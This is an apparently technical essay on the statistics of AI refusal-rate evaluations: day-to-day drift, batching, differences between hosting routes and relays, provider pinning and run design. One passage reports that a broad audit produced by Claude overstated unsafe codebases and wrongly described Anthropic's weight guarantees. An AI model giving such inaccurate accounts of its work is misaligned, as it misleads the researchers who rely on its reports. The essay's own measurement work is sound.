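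In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) found a jump of this kind outside safety when they gave GPT models the same materials-science test repeatedly over 18 months. GPT-4o's error differed from its average by up to 43%, compared with 9% to 19% for the other models. They attribute this to an endpoint change on 20 November 2024.

In the best-known study of drift, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found substantial changes in behaviour between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those models are now outdated, and comparing versions released months apart doesn't show how much one version varies from day to day. Evaluators can avoid drift caused by version changes by requesting a dated version, but this doesn't prevent drift from other causes.

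Faults can change a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded Claude's responses in August and September 2025. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to words that did not belong, such as Thai words in an English answer. The third was a compiler error that could exclude the most likely next word, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

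Anthropic published no refusal rates for this period, but we can calculate how much a routing error could change them. If a share w of requests goes to faulty servers, and the refusal rate there differs by δ, the overall rate changes by w × δ. If w is 0.8%, the rate can't change by more than 0.8 points, even if the faulty servers reversed every label. If w is 16%, as in the worst hour, a difference of 20 points would change the overall rate by 3.2 points. The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same server. If all of an evaluator's requests had gone to the same server, about one run in six during the worst hour would have shown the full 20-point difference, and the others none.

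On Amazon Bedrock the misrouted share never exceeded 0.18%, so an evaluator there would have seen almost no degradation. In the additive model this is a route-by-day effect. Anthropic states that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Its own evaluations missed the degradation, and it concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Evaluators can also cause apparent drift. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, at first found apparent drifts of 43, 44 and 51 points between repeats of the same test. They had grouped runs by the recorded configuration, which left out differences in a system message and in the layout of the request. The jumps disappeared once they compared only runs that matched on these as well. Zhu and Zhang had to discard a day of data because two copies of their program had written to the same folder at once.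 It makes sense to compare the exact requests sent on both days before suspecting the provider, since this takes little time.

### Whether batching alone could move the average

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how often batching changes a refusal. The initial study ran the same prompts under different batch conditions on three open models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, producing 31,410 scored results. Automated scoring found a changed safety label in 0.51% of cases. A single reviewer then examined 63 candidate changes and accepted 17 as genuine. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as when a model refused both times in different words. The corrected rate is about 0.16%.

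In a run of 1,600 responses, 0.16% is two or three responses. Even if all of them changed from refusal to compliance, the refusal rate would fall by only 0.16 percentage points. A fall of 3 percentage points would take about 19 times as many genuine changes, all in the same direction.

The changes go both ways. When Kadadekar extended the work to 15 models, 159 labels changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed the other way, so about two thirds of the changes cancelled out. The share of changed labels ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. With the same imbalance, the refusal rate of the model with the highest share would rise by about 0.8 points. That may be too high, because the manual review covered candidates from the initial study and the 2.39% may include the same kind of scoring errors.

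If labels change independently across prompts, the changes affect the average even less. When two runs disagree on a share f of their labels, the variance of a single label is about f/2, by the same reasoning as for a judge that reads a response twice. For 1,600 responses, this gives a standard error of 0.07 points at f = 0.16% and 0.27 points at f = 2.39%, which is sampling error rather than drift.

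Batching could produce a real day effect if busy servers consistently pushed the model in one direction. Kadadekar tested a related possibility, that the other requests in a batch affect the answer, using a server that adds and removes requests while the batch is running. The test found no effect on the overall rate, but it could detect only effects of about 4.7 points or more, and Kadadekar could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. There were only 31 label changes in 14,250 records, 28 of them towards unsafe answers. This is some evidence for a consistent direction, but there were too few changes to matter for an average.

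These models are much smaller than commercial ones, and a rounding difference has more chances to change the outcome when a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Zhu and Zhang found more disagreement on a hosted commercial model. They asked it to rank ten candidate solutions to arithmetic problems, and identical requests produced a different first choice about 5% of the time. If refusals changed that often, and independently, the changes would add a standard error of 0.4 points to a run of 1,600 responses.

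Serving software can use batch-invariant routines, which give the same result whatever the batch size. When Kadadekar reran 55 sensitive cases, the label changed in 22 with the standard software and in none with the batch-invariant version. But when Zhu and Zhang hosted a model themselves with batch-invariant routines, heavy load still raised disagreement 8.4-fold. Each result comes from a single software setup, so how well these routines work in general is still uncertain.

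Rounding alone is therefore very unlikely to move an average refusal rate by several points. An evaluator who sees a change of that size should look for a new version, filter, instruction or piece of code. A bug that depends on batch size, like the compiler error in Anthropic's postmortem, could also cause a change that large, because it alters the next-word probabilities far more than rounding does.

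### What repeated tests have found

The closest evidence on safety rates comes from Zhang and colleagues, who measured the share of responses that a classifier judged harmful. They tested 18 cells (combinations of a model with a set of conditions) on more than one day, with about 100 prompts per cell and a temperature of 0. A cell's rate differed by 0 to 10 percentage points between days, with a median of 2 and a 90th percentile of 6.

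These differences include sampling error, so the drift between days must be smaller than they suggest. If each cell had two runs and the errors are roughly normal, a median difference of 2 points implies a standard deviation of 2.1 points for a single run, and a 90th percentile of 6 points implies 2.6. Suppose v, the average variance of a response around its own prompt's probability, is 0.0333, as in the invented 400-prompt test. The sampling error for 100 responses is then 1.8 points, and subtracting its variance leaves a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.8 points for drift. If v were 0.07, sampling error would explain all of the variation.

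This estimate is rough. Zhang and colleagues describe the repeats as opportunistic, and the cells that someone happens to rerun may not be typical.

*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) reports a much larger change. Claude Opus 5 adopted a false colour code from a tool result in 14 of 24 trials on 9 August 2026 and in 7 of 24 on 13 August. The rate fell by 29 percentage points, but the standard error of that difference is about 14, so the true change could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 50 points.

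Fisher's exact test, which is suited to such small counts, gives p = 0.080 for the difference. A test that compares the two runs within each of six versions of the task gives p = 0.021. This p-value is lower because adoption depended heavily on the code word. In the first run, the model adopted SABLE in all 8 trials and AMBER in only 2 of 8. Comparing the runs within each version removes this variation from the error, just as holding the prompts fixed does for a refusal rate.

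Bronder's comparison is weak evidence for drift. Bronder made it only after seeing the results, and the item identifiers in the prompts had also changed between runs. The model was available only under an alias, so even if the difference in results is real, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the model version changed. The comparison also measured an outcome other than refusal.

Zhu and Zhang designed their study to separate variation between days from variation within them. They sent the same 100 ranking requests five times a day, at least two hours apart, on two days. Two sets of answers from the same day typically agreed on 80.5% of the full rankings, and two sets from different days on 80.0%. A replication over five more days in August 2026 gave 81.5% for the same day and 81.0% for different days. They also tested models from four providers on two days each. Same-day agreement ranged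 from 74% to 88%, but none of the four had noticeably lower agreement across days.

This is good evidence that, on the days sampled, the models didn't often change their answers to these requests in any major way. It tells us less about a refusal rate, because drift affects agreement and averages differently. Suppose a model refuses a prompt with probability q₁ on one day and q₂ on another. Two responses from different days disagree with probability

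q₁(1−q₂) + q₂(1−q₁)

Two responses from the same day disagree, on average over the two days, with probability

q₁(1−q₁) + q₂(1−q₂)

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves (q₁−q₂)², so the extra disagreement between days is the average, over the prompts, of the squared change in probability.

When a refusal rate falls by 5 percentage points, the effect on disagreement between days depends on how the change is spread across prompts. If the refusal probability falls by 5 points on every prompt, disagreement rises by only 0.05², or 0.25 points. If 5% of the prompts switch from certain refusal to certain compliance, disagreement rises by 5 points. In Zhu and Zhang's longer replication, the 95% interval for the extra disagreement runs from about −1 to +3 points. A refusal test with that precision would probably detect the concentrated change and almost certainly miss the even one.

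Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, found that scores differed more between days than within a day. Five chatbot configurations, reached through consumer interfaces, scored 40 presidential actions and 15 hypothetical reforms twice a day for 30 days from 13 September 2026. On the −5 to +5 scale used for the actions, two scores from the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 on average, depending on the chatbot, and scores from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20.

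Runs on the same day listed the items in the same order, but the order changed between days. Vasilyev thinks this change most likely explains the jump, since every chatbot showed the jump and one more day of news could hardly change the verdict on a policy from years ago.

After the first day, the differences kept growing slowly. For every chatbot except Mistral's, the actions' scores differed by 0.06 to 0.14 more between runs 25 days apart than between runs one day apart. A new random order each day can't explain this, because it affects both comparisons equally. The slow growth is therefore better evidence of drift than the larger overnight jump. But the scores came from consumer interfaces, where web search and hidden instructions can change along with the model.

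### When drift outweighs sampling error

Let σday be the between-day standard deviation on one route, the square root of Var(D) + Var(RD). A single run's rate then has variance σ²day + v/n, and drift and sampling error contribute equally when v/n = σ²day, which means n = v/σ²day. Since v is at most p(1−p), a cautious version needs only the rate:

n* = p(1−p)/σ²day

Drift is certain to be the larger source of error in a run with more than n* responses. It may still be larger in a run with fewer, because v is usually below its maximum. The table gives n* for a refusal rate of 80%, where p(1−p) is 0.16, and the corresponding crossover for the invented 400-prompt test, where v is 0.0333.

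| Daily standard deviation (points) | n* using p(1−p) | Crossover with v = 0.0333 | Drift's share of the variance at 1,600 responses, using p(1−p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,600 | 333 | 50% |
| 2 | 400 | 83 | 80% |
| 3 | 178 | 37 | 90% |
| 5 | 64 | 13 | 96% |

The last column is n/(n + n*). At the crossover, the total standard deviation is √2 × σday, which is 41% above the limit it approaches as more responses are collected on one day. Collecting ten times as many responses would bring it within 5% of that limit.

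Because n* is inversely proportional to the square of σday, a small uncertainty about drift leads to a large uncertainty about n*. If the daily standard deviation is 1 point, n* is 1,600, but if it is 2 points, n* is only 400.

Zhang and colleagues' repeats give a rough drift estimate of 1.0 to 1.8 points. At a refusal rate of 80%, n* would be about 1,600 for the low estimate and 500 for the high one, and drift would account for half to three quarters of the variance in a run of 1,600 responses. But their results are also compatible with no drift. None of these studies repeated a large refusal test every day for weeks, so evaluators have to estimate σday from their own repeated runs.

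Drift often adds little to the total error in small tests, even when it is real. With 100 responses, an 80% refusal rate and day-to-day drift with a standard deviation of 2 points, the binomial formula gives a sampling error of 4.0 points. Including drift raises the total error to 4.5 points, so ignoring it understates the error by about a tenth.

Drift is also negligible if rounding is its only cause. Kadadekar's genuine changes could not produce a daily standard deviation as high as 0.16 points in the three small models, and even that would give an n* of 62,500. Rounding may well be the only cause for an evaluator who runs an open model on their own hardware with the same weights, software and settings every day. Commercial APIs don't allow this control, so calculations for them should include a between-day term until repeated runs show that it is small.

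For the same amount of drift, n* is lower when the rate is near 0% or 100%. At 98% refusal, p(1−p) is 0.0196, so a daily standard deviation of 1 percentage point equals the sampling error at 196 responses and exceeds it in larger samples. Drift may be smaller at such rates, though, because only a few prompts get a refusal on some runs and not on others.

### Random variation, trends and steps

The crossover formula assumes that each day's rate varies randomly around a constant mean. If so, averaging over ten independent days divides the between-day variance by ten. A trend or step change breaks this assumption and makes the average misleading.

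With a trend, the rate moves steadily in one direction. A fall of 0.1 points a day is invisible from one day to the next but adds up to 3 points in a month. The monthly average then describes the middle of the month, and a repeat at the end would probably come out lower. To detect a trend, the evaluator can compare runs at different separations. If the rate changes by β points a day, the expected squared difference between two runs d days apart is

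2(σ²day + v/n) + β²d²

If the variation is purely random, β is zero and the expected difference between two days doesn't depend on how far apart the days are. A difference that grows with separation so rules out purely random variation, but it doesn't prove a gradual trend, because a sudden step can produce the same pattern.

In Vasilyev's study, a single abrupt change made Mistral's chatbot appear to drift gradually. The scores it gave the actions differed by 0.67 on average between runs one day apart, rising steadily to about 1.0 between runs 25 days apart. But the daily figures show only one abrupt change, on 27 September (day 15), when the account moved to a new version of the interface. Only one of the 29 pairs of consecutive days straddles that date, compared with ten of the 20 pairs ten days apart. The average difference rises with longer separations because more of the comparisons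 are between the old system and the new one. Plotting the daily rates avoids this confusion.

After the change, Mistral's average confidence in its scores for the actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, and its comments on them became almost three times as long. Every day after the change had lower average confidence and longer comments than any day before it. Vasilyev advises treating the data as coming from two systems.

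Suppose a model refuses 80% of the time for ten days and 74% for the next ten, with hardly any other variation. The average is 77%, a rate the model never had, and the standard deviation over the 20 days is about 3 points. An evaluator who treated this as random variation would expect the next day's rate to fall between about 71% and 83%. If the change lasts, the rate will be close to 74%. A correct report gives the date of the change and the rates before and after it, and bases any prediction only on the later rate.

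Some changes are temporary. In Vasilyev's study, Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort setting gave 14.3% of the actions a score of zero, meaning no material long-run effect, on five days between 15 and 21 September. The share was about 12 points lower, at 2.5%, on the other days before 22 September, and 0.2% from that date on. It resembles a safety rate because it is the share of responses with a particular label. Vasilyev found no documented change to the model's instructions that could explain the shift. The standard deviation of these levels over the month is about 5 points, but it describes the period badly because the share was low on 25 days and high on five.

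An evaluator who looks for unusual days after seeing the results will find some even in random data. A single step change could fall in 29 places in a 30-day series, and the best-fitting one will often seem significant by chance. Vasilyev therefore tested the Opus 5 change by splitting the month at 22 September, the day a newer model, Opus 5.5, came out. That split grouped four ordinary days with the five unusual ones, but the difference in zero scores was still clear (p < 0.0001).

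A step is more credible when evidence other than the rate supports it, such as a release note, a new version string, or a sudden change in the length or style of the responses. In Vasilyev's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2026, but on six days it gave August, and its comments were about 16% longer on those days. Opus 5 showed no such change in comment length or stated cutoff. The lack of such evidence doesn't rule out a step, so an evaluator who suspects one can keep testing to see whether the new level lasts.

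In a longer series summarized by Vasilyev, Cen and colleagues (2025) queried twelve models almost daily during the 2024 US election season. They found both gradual drift and abrupt steps, and only some of the steps coincided with known updates. A comparison of two test dates, like Bronder's, can't distinguish these patterns from random variation.

Consecutive days are often not independent either. If a faulty configuration stays in place for a week, seven daily runs measure that configuration well but give little more information about the long-run rate than one run would. Temporary episodes belong in the between-day variance if they recur every few weeks, because a repeat on a randomly chosen day may fall into one. A month with a single episode gives almost no information about how often episodes occur.

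## How much a rate differs between routes

In the tests published so far, most routes to the same named model agree within a few percentage points, but a minority differ by 15 points or more. Nearly all of this evidence is about how often the model answers correctly, and very little is about how often it refuses.

### What the model name leaves open

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a hosted model as a "service object", whose definition includes the model version, provider, protocol, usable context length, price, speed, reliability and time of measurement. Differences between hosts in several of these, though not in price, can affect whether the model refuses a request.

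| What differs | What happens | Likely effect on a refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numerical precision | The host stores weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 | Borderline prompts change, in either direction |
| Chat template | The markers around instructions, user messages and replies are wrong or outdated | Trained refusals may weaken |
| Added instructions | The platform puts its own text before the user's | Possibly large, in either direction |
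| Content filter | A separate system blocks the request or the reply | Usually a rise |
| Ignored settings | The host disregards the requested temperature or reasoning effort | Depends on the model |
| Truncation | The host cuts replies short or returns nothing | Depends on the counting rule |
| Hardware and serving software | Rounding differs | Usually small |
| Substitution | The host sends some requests to another model | A move towards the other model's rate |

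Epoch AI ran into several of these when it tested open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. OpenRouter, a widely used router, did not pass the reasoning setting correctly to Amazon Bedrock, so GPT-OSS 120B performed the same there at all three levels of reasoning effort. SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras cut replies off before they reached the length the request allowed. Hosts served the recently released GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, which suggests that some route differences fade as hosts fix their bugs.

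Content filters have their most direct effect on refusal rates. The positive control in *RefusalBench* has 15 biology prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, each sent five times. Four Anthropic models refused all 75 requests, but every refusal was a filtered response with no text from the model. The 100% rate therefore doesn't show whether the same weights would have refused or answered without the filter.

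Added instructions can also change a rate substantially. In a side experiment, *RefusalBench* tested four versions of the system prompt (the instructions that precede the user's message) on five models, using 36 prompts. The two Anthropic models' refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 points across the versions. The other three models' rates varied by 27 to 87 points, mostly because one version told the model to refuse when in doubt. Few hosts would add such a blunt instruction, but an evaluator who can't see the added text can't rule out a milder one.

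Truncated and empty replies can change a rate by a few points, depending on how the evaluator counts them. On the riskiest prompts in *RefusalBench*, DeepSeek R1 never refused directly or indirectly, but 4.7% of its results were "non-responsive", a label that covers truncated and off-topic replies. Its refusal rate there is 4.7% if those results count as refusals and 0% if they don't. If a host returns nothing for 3% of requests and the model refuses 80% of the rest, the measured rate is 80% when the evaluator drops the empty replies, 77.6% when they count as non-refusals, and 80.6% when they count as refusals. Counting them as refusals can therefore make a faulty host look slightly safer than a working one.

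### Variation within and between hosts

In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) had eight open models classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence. They reached the models through 33 hosts on OpenRouter and ran five model configurations on their own hardware, collecting about a million labels in total. On their own hardware at temperature 0, each sentence got the same label on every repeat. Through OpenRouter, the share of sentences that got the same label all 100 times ranged from 26% to 92%, depending on the model.

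The low figure sounds worse than it is, because a single odd label in 100 is enough to disqualify a sentence. If each label had an independent 1.3% chance of departing from the sentence's usual one, only about 27% of sentences would survive 100 repeats. (The average chance is higher if a few close calls produce most of the changes.)

For five of the eight models, most of the variance in single labels arose among repeats at the same host. The choice of host can still matter for a rate, because collecting more responses from one host reduces only the variance within that host. At a refusal rate of 80%, a single label has a variance of 0.16. If hosts account for only 1% of that, the variance between them is 0.0016, which is a standard deviation of 4 points. In a run of 1,600 responses from one host, the other 99% contributes a standard deviation of about 1 point.

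This calculation assumes that a host shifts the chance of refusal in the same direction on every prompt. If it makes refusal more likely on some prompts and less likely on others, the shifts partly cancel and the overall refusal rate changes less. The published shares of variance don't show which of these happens, and the task was classification, so the study can't provide a standard deviation for refusal rates.

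He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List*, looked for lasting differences between providers. They pinned every request to a provider they chose and turned off fallbacks, so the router could not switch to another provider if the first one failed. They tested six open models and repeated the measurements 13 and 43 days after the first wave.

In the short tests, Llama 3.3 70B classified sentiment without a mistake on all nine providers, but its accuracy on maths problems ranged from 40% to 75% across eleven providers. Chance could explain much of that range. Many of the maths scores are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 questions per provider. If eleven identical providers each answered 20 questions independently, with a true accuracy near 60%, the best and worst scores would differ by about 35 percentage points on average. Using the same questions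 for every provider reduces that gap, but probably not to a few points.

The longer tests, with 100 or 150 questions each, are better evidence. Many providers of the same model scored about the same, but one host of Llama 3.3 70B was close to the others on general knowledge and far below them on multi-step reasoning. He and colleagues also found that accuracy differed sharply between hosts that advertised the same numerical precision, and that price had almost no relation to accuracy (median rank correlation of 0.05).

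A host that does well on a knowledge test may still handle refusals differently, for the same reason that it may fail at reasoning. Checking whether a host preserves a model's refusals requires testing refusals on that host.

### A contaminated paper

A bad route can undermine a published finding. Arun Jose's NeurIPS 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reported that some models write hard-to-read reasoning before they answer. In April 2026 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist revisited the result and found that capability and legibility varied drastically among hosts, even those that appeared to use the same 8-bit precision. Jose accepted that faulty model inference had contaminated the results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims.

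The case became widely known alongside a much broader claim that 31 of 32 research codebases with results from OpenRouter used it unsafely. That number deserves little weight. Claude produced it, and a person only spot-checked it. Critics pointed out that the count included MathArena, a mathematics benchmark, as AI safety research. "Unsafely" meant only that the code did not rule out every route problem, and nobody had shown that the results were wrong.

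A companion audit, also by Claude, wrongly stated that Anthropic gives no written guarantee of fixed weights behind a dated model name. Anthropic's documentation states that the company does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID. The practical advice holds despite these errors, and the harshest critic agreed with it. Measurements by He and colleagues independently support two of the narrower warnings, that neither a high price nor a precision label shows that a host serves a model faithfully.

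### Relays that refuse more often

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) audited 20 relays, which are services that resell access to other companies' models, often at a discount. A relay can read and change both the request and the reply. They tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, using 25 questions per model that the official version answered reliably and cheaper models tended to miss. Each relay and the official API answered every question five times.

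The audit flagged a relay if its accuracy differed from the official accuracy by more than a statistical threshold. It flagged seven of the ten low-price relays for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more (p = 0.07). The differences fall into two groups. Of the 36 relay-model pairs, 22 were within 4 points of the official accuracy, 11 were at least 15 points below it, and only three were in between.

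Wu and colleagues can't say what caused the gaps. A relay could lower accuracy by substituting a cheaper model, adding instructions, changing the reasoning setting or returning stored answers. Three relays reported about 4,400 input tokens (pieces of text) for one short request that the official API counted as 36. Either a hidden system prompt or altered token accounting would explain the excess.

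Two of the flags depended on refusals. Relay R14 answered 88.0% of the Opus 5 questions correctly, against 96.8% through the official API, in a count that treated refusals as wrong answers. When the refusals were left out, the flag disappeared. (It also disappeared with a slightly different set of questions, so this gap was close to the threshold anyway.)

Relay R12 is the stronger case. In the second round, Opus 5 refused 29 of 135 harmless requests through R12 and 1 through the official API, a gap of about 21 percentage points. The requests were 27 questions asked five times each, so Opus 5 must have refused at least six different questions through R12. With the refusals excluded, the audit detected no difference in R12's answers. This is direct evidence that a route can change a refusal rate substantially, but it comes from one relay and the cause is unknown.

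R12 had looked normal in the first round. The audit retested 35 pairs after 11 to 18 days, and seven gained or lost a flag. With the same statistical correction in both rounds, six did. Some of those changes are probably noise, because three of the five lost flags had started with gaps below 9 points and the audit never compared the official API with itself in the same way. But GPT-6 Astra's accuracy gap at relay R17 fell from 24.0 points to 3.2, and its accuracy at R02 went from 2.4 points above the official API's to 24.8 points below. Changes that large suggest that the gap between a relay and the official API itself varies from day to day.

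An accuracy check can also miss a model substitution that would change the refusal rate. Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that sends a quarter of its GPT-6 Astra requests to the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, and their test flagged it only 4% of the time. If Luna refused 20 percentage points less often than Astra, the relay's refusal rate would be 5 points lower than Astra's.

### When the model and the route change together

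These studies hold the model name fixed and vary the route. A comparison of different companies' models usually varies both. If model A runs only on route 1 and model B only on route 2, then

difference in rates = difference between models + difference between routes + error

and no number of responses can separate the first two terms.

The main result of *RefusalBench* has this problem. A regression across 18 models and 12,684 responses, adjusted for task type and risk level, gives Anthropic's models an odds ratio of 21.03 for refusal. This means their odds of refusal, p/(1−p), were about 21 times as high as the other models' odds. That single figure also averages over very different gaps. The odds ratio calculated from the raw rates is about 5 on benign prompts (43.8% against 12.9%) and about 68 on borderline ones (93.1% against 16.5%).

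*RefusalBench* tested its models through Anthropic's own API, OpenRouter and Amazon Bedrock, and its regression has no term for the route. Determining whether the effect comes from Anthropic's weights or its filters would require testing the same Claude model through several routes with different filtering, so the paper attributes the effect to the access path as a whole.

One of its arguments for that reading is that 2,218 of Anthropic's 2,223 refusals carry the same reason code, "safety policy". The evaluation assigned that code automatically to any reply that a provider's filter had blocked, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Stronger evidence is that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 differed in only 6 of 703 matched trials at a temperature of 0.7. Repeated runs of a single model can differ far more often, as those of Llama 3.1 8B did in Larsen's data. The 99% agreement could well come from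 a shared filter, but similar training could also produce it on prompts with clear-cut answers.

The uncertainty of the odds ratio depends heavily on the choice of cluster. The 95% interval is 14.6 to 30.3 with clustering by prompt and 5.7 to 77.6 with clustering by model, which is 3.6 times as wide on the logarithmic scale that the regression uses.

The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty about how Anthropic's models differ from the rest. All of a model's roughly 700 responses come from the same company, so the comparison is between 4 models and 14 others, however many prompts are used. Clustering by prompt treats a model's responses to different prompts as independent evidence about the company.

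Even the range of 5.7 to 77.6 may be too narrow, because the four Anthropic models share a developer and perhaps a filter, so they aren't independent draws. This kind of standard error also tends to be too small with so few clusters. The same reasoning applies to routes. If a test sends 10,000 prompts through each of three hosts, it has 30,000 responses but only three observations of how hosts differ.

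### Why a large sample doesn't average out a router

The differences between hosts would become random noise if a router drew a host at random for each request, with the same probabilities every time. The run's rate would then estimate a stable average over hosts, and the ordinary sampling error would cover the variation between them.

Routers don't work that way. They favour some hosts over others, and when a host goes down they send its requests to those that remain. The shares can therefore change between runs. Let wⱼ be the share of a run's requests that goes to host j and pⱼ the refusal rate there. The run's expected rate is

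Σ wⱼpⱼ

and a second run with shares wⱼ′ will differ from it by Σ (wⱼ′ − wⱼ)pⱼ, even if no host changes at all.

The share of requests that goes to each host can vary a lot between runs. In nostalgebraist's logs for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, one run under a single configuration sent 90 requests to the host Nebius and 10 to DeepInfra, and another sent 15 to Nebius and 85 to DeepInfra. If the two hosts' refusal rates differed by 8 points, the change in shares alone would move the overall rate by 6 points (0.75 × 8).

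The number of responses doesn't appear in that calculation. A run of 100,000 responses measures the rate for its mixture of hosts very precisely, but the next run may have a different mixture. The risk is greatest in a before-and-after comparison. If the baseline runs on Monday and the modified prompt on Tuesday, a change of host between them will look like an effect of the modification.

Recording the host of every response solves part of the problem, because the evaluator can then calculate a rate for each host and weight those rates the same way in every run. This works only if the hosts received comparable prompts and each returned enough responses. A router may, for example, send long prompts to hosts that accept long inputs, so a difference between hosts would partly reflect the prompts. And 10 requests to DeepInfra are too few to estimate its refusal rate well.

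### What pinning secures

Pinning a provider with fallbacks off keeps the mixture of providers from changing, because every response comes from the named provider and an outage causes a visible error instead of a silent switch. Evaluators who use third-party hosts should do at least this, and it has few drawbacks beyond some failed requests.

Pinning a request to a provider doesn't control how the provider handles it. The within-host variation that Higton and colleagues found would remain, as would drift on that route. A provider may run several kinds of hardware, and a relay may forward requests to hosts of its own. In a 43-day study by He and colleagues that pinned every request, the cheapest provider that met their standards for accuracy and availability changed in 4 of 17 comparisons in the first 13 days and in 2 of 18 over the next 30. Most of those changes came from outages, rate limits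 or providers leaving the market, but some came from a drop in quality.

Provider exits are awkward for repeat tests, because the pinned route may no longer exist when someone tries to check the result.

Pinning also turns routing problems into missing data, and in a refusal test the responses may not be missing at random. In the audit by Wu and colleagues, a relay called R05 disabled the testers' access keys three times over the two rounds after safety refusals. It supplied only 76 of 125 scored responses for Opus 5 in the second round. Harmful prompts would probably trigger such a rule more often than knowledge questions did, and which prompts went unanswered would depend on their order. An evaluator should report how many requests failed on each route and check whether prompts that the model tends to refuse fail more often.

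Evaluators of open models have much more control when they run the weights on their own or rented hardware. They choose the precision, template and serving software, can publish all three, and know that no hidden filter is at work. The result describes that configuration, and users who reach the model through a commercial host may get a different refusal rate. To support a claim about what those users experience, evaluators have to test the hosts as well.

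### A fixed list or a sample of routes

An evaluator with results from several routes can treat them as a fixed list or as a sample. With a fixed list, the claim covers only those routes, for example that the model refuses 80% of the prompts through the developer's API, 78% through a cloud platform and 71% through a third-party host. Each route gets its own rate and interval. A repeat would use the same route, so Var(R), the variance of lasting differences among routes, doesn't add to the error.

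If we treat the routes as a sample, we can make a broader claim that covers untested routes. The interval must then include Var(R), and the number of routes limits how well we can estimate it. The three rates above have a mean of 76.3% and a standard deviation of 4.7 points. If rates are roughly normally distributed across routes and we ignore sampling error, the 95% prediction interval for a fourth route runs from 53% to almost 100%. An interval that wide is almost useless, and the three separate rates are far more informative.

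A sample also needs a defined population and a rule for drawing from it. Wu and colleagues had rules for finding relays, but they admitted only services with an English interface, payment by card or PayPal, and a deposit of at most $15. They caution that the sample was not random. Convenience influences the selection even more when evaluators use only the providers where they already have accounts. The interval then describes routes like those, not providers in general.

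Sometimes there are few enough routes to test them all. Li and colleagues counted 23 providers that offered DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025, among 29 listed by the platform that supplied their data. Testing all 23 would eliminate sampling error from the choice of routes, at least until the list changed. The unweighted average would still be the rate at a typical provider, which may be far from the rate for a typical user if most traffic goes to two or three providers.

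The audit's accuracy gaps were mostly near zero, with a second group well below zero. If refusal rates follow the same pattern, a standard deviation overstates how much the good routes differ and understates how far off a bad one can be. An interval based on a normal distribution would describe neither group well, and a sample of three or four routes could easily include no bad ones.

For most safety tests, the fixed list is therefore the better choice. An evaluator who also wants to draw conclusions about third-party hosts in general can report the developer's API and the main cloud platforms individually, then sample at random from a published list of the remaining hosts. The report should give every sampled host's rate so readers can see whether the spread comes from all of the hosts or from one.

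## Planning the runs

An interval reflects only the kinds of variation present in the runs used to compute it, so the evaluator has to decide which kinds it should reflect before the first run.

### Choosing the target

| The interval should describe a repeat on another day through | Runs it requires |
| --- | --- |
| The same route | One route on several days |
| Any route on a named list | Every listed route on every test day |
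| An unlisted route | A random sample of routes, each on every test day |

As argued above, a named list is enough for most safety tests.

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, estimate only the average over a "fixed cohort" of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. Before seeing any outcome, they randomly choose which of the 4,400 runs to carry out, and their method guarantees 95% coverage of that average. The guarantee doesn't extend to runs outside the cohort, such as a new run next week.

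### Crossing routes with days

If the plan includes several routes, each should run on every test day. Any day-to-day drift that shifts all routes equally then cancels out when they are compared.

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, came close to this design. He sent 70 prompts about medical-device documents to seven models through two routes each, five times on each of two days. The models had to label each requirement as satisfied, not satisfied or impossible to determine. Within each day, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave every prompt the same label in all five runs through both routes. Between the two days, the label changed on one prompt through one route and on two through the other. Those changes would move a rate by at most 3 points, but a one-day test would have shown no variation in the labels.

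The crossing of routes and dates was incomplete because, for three of the seven models, Suzuki began testing one route three or eight days after the other. GPT-6 Luna changed its label on 14 prompts through OpenAI's API on 4 October and on 18 through Microsoft's Azure on 7 October, so the effect of the route can't be separated from that of the date. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 are easier to interpret because testing on both routes started on 4 October. It changed its label on four prompts through Anthropic's API and on none through Amazon Bedrock, but this difference could still be chance (p = 0.125).

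Evaluators can also change routes without meaning to. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a test of model judges, the usual host of an open model didn't return word probabilities, so a follow-up run used another host. On the same 147 cases, the rate of one type of judging error was 48.3% on the first host and 38.8% on the second. The 95% intervals overlap, and the paper doesn't claim a real difference. If the follow-up had also tested a new prompt, evaluators could easily have mistaken the 9.5-point gap for the prompt's effect.

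The prompts must be the same on every day and route. In the hypothetical 400-prompt test, drawing 400 new prompts each day would add day-to-day variation with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, as much as moderate drift would.

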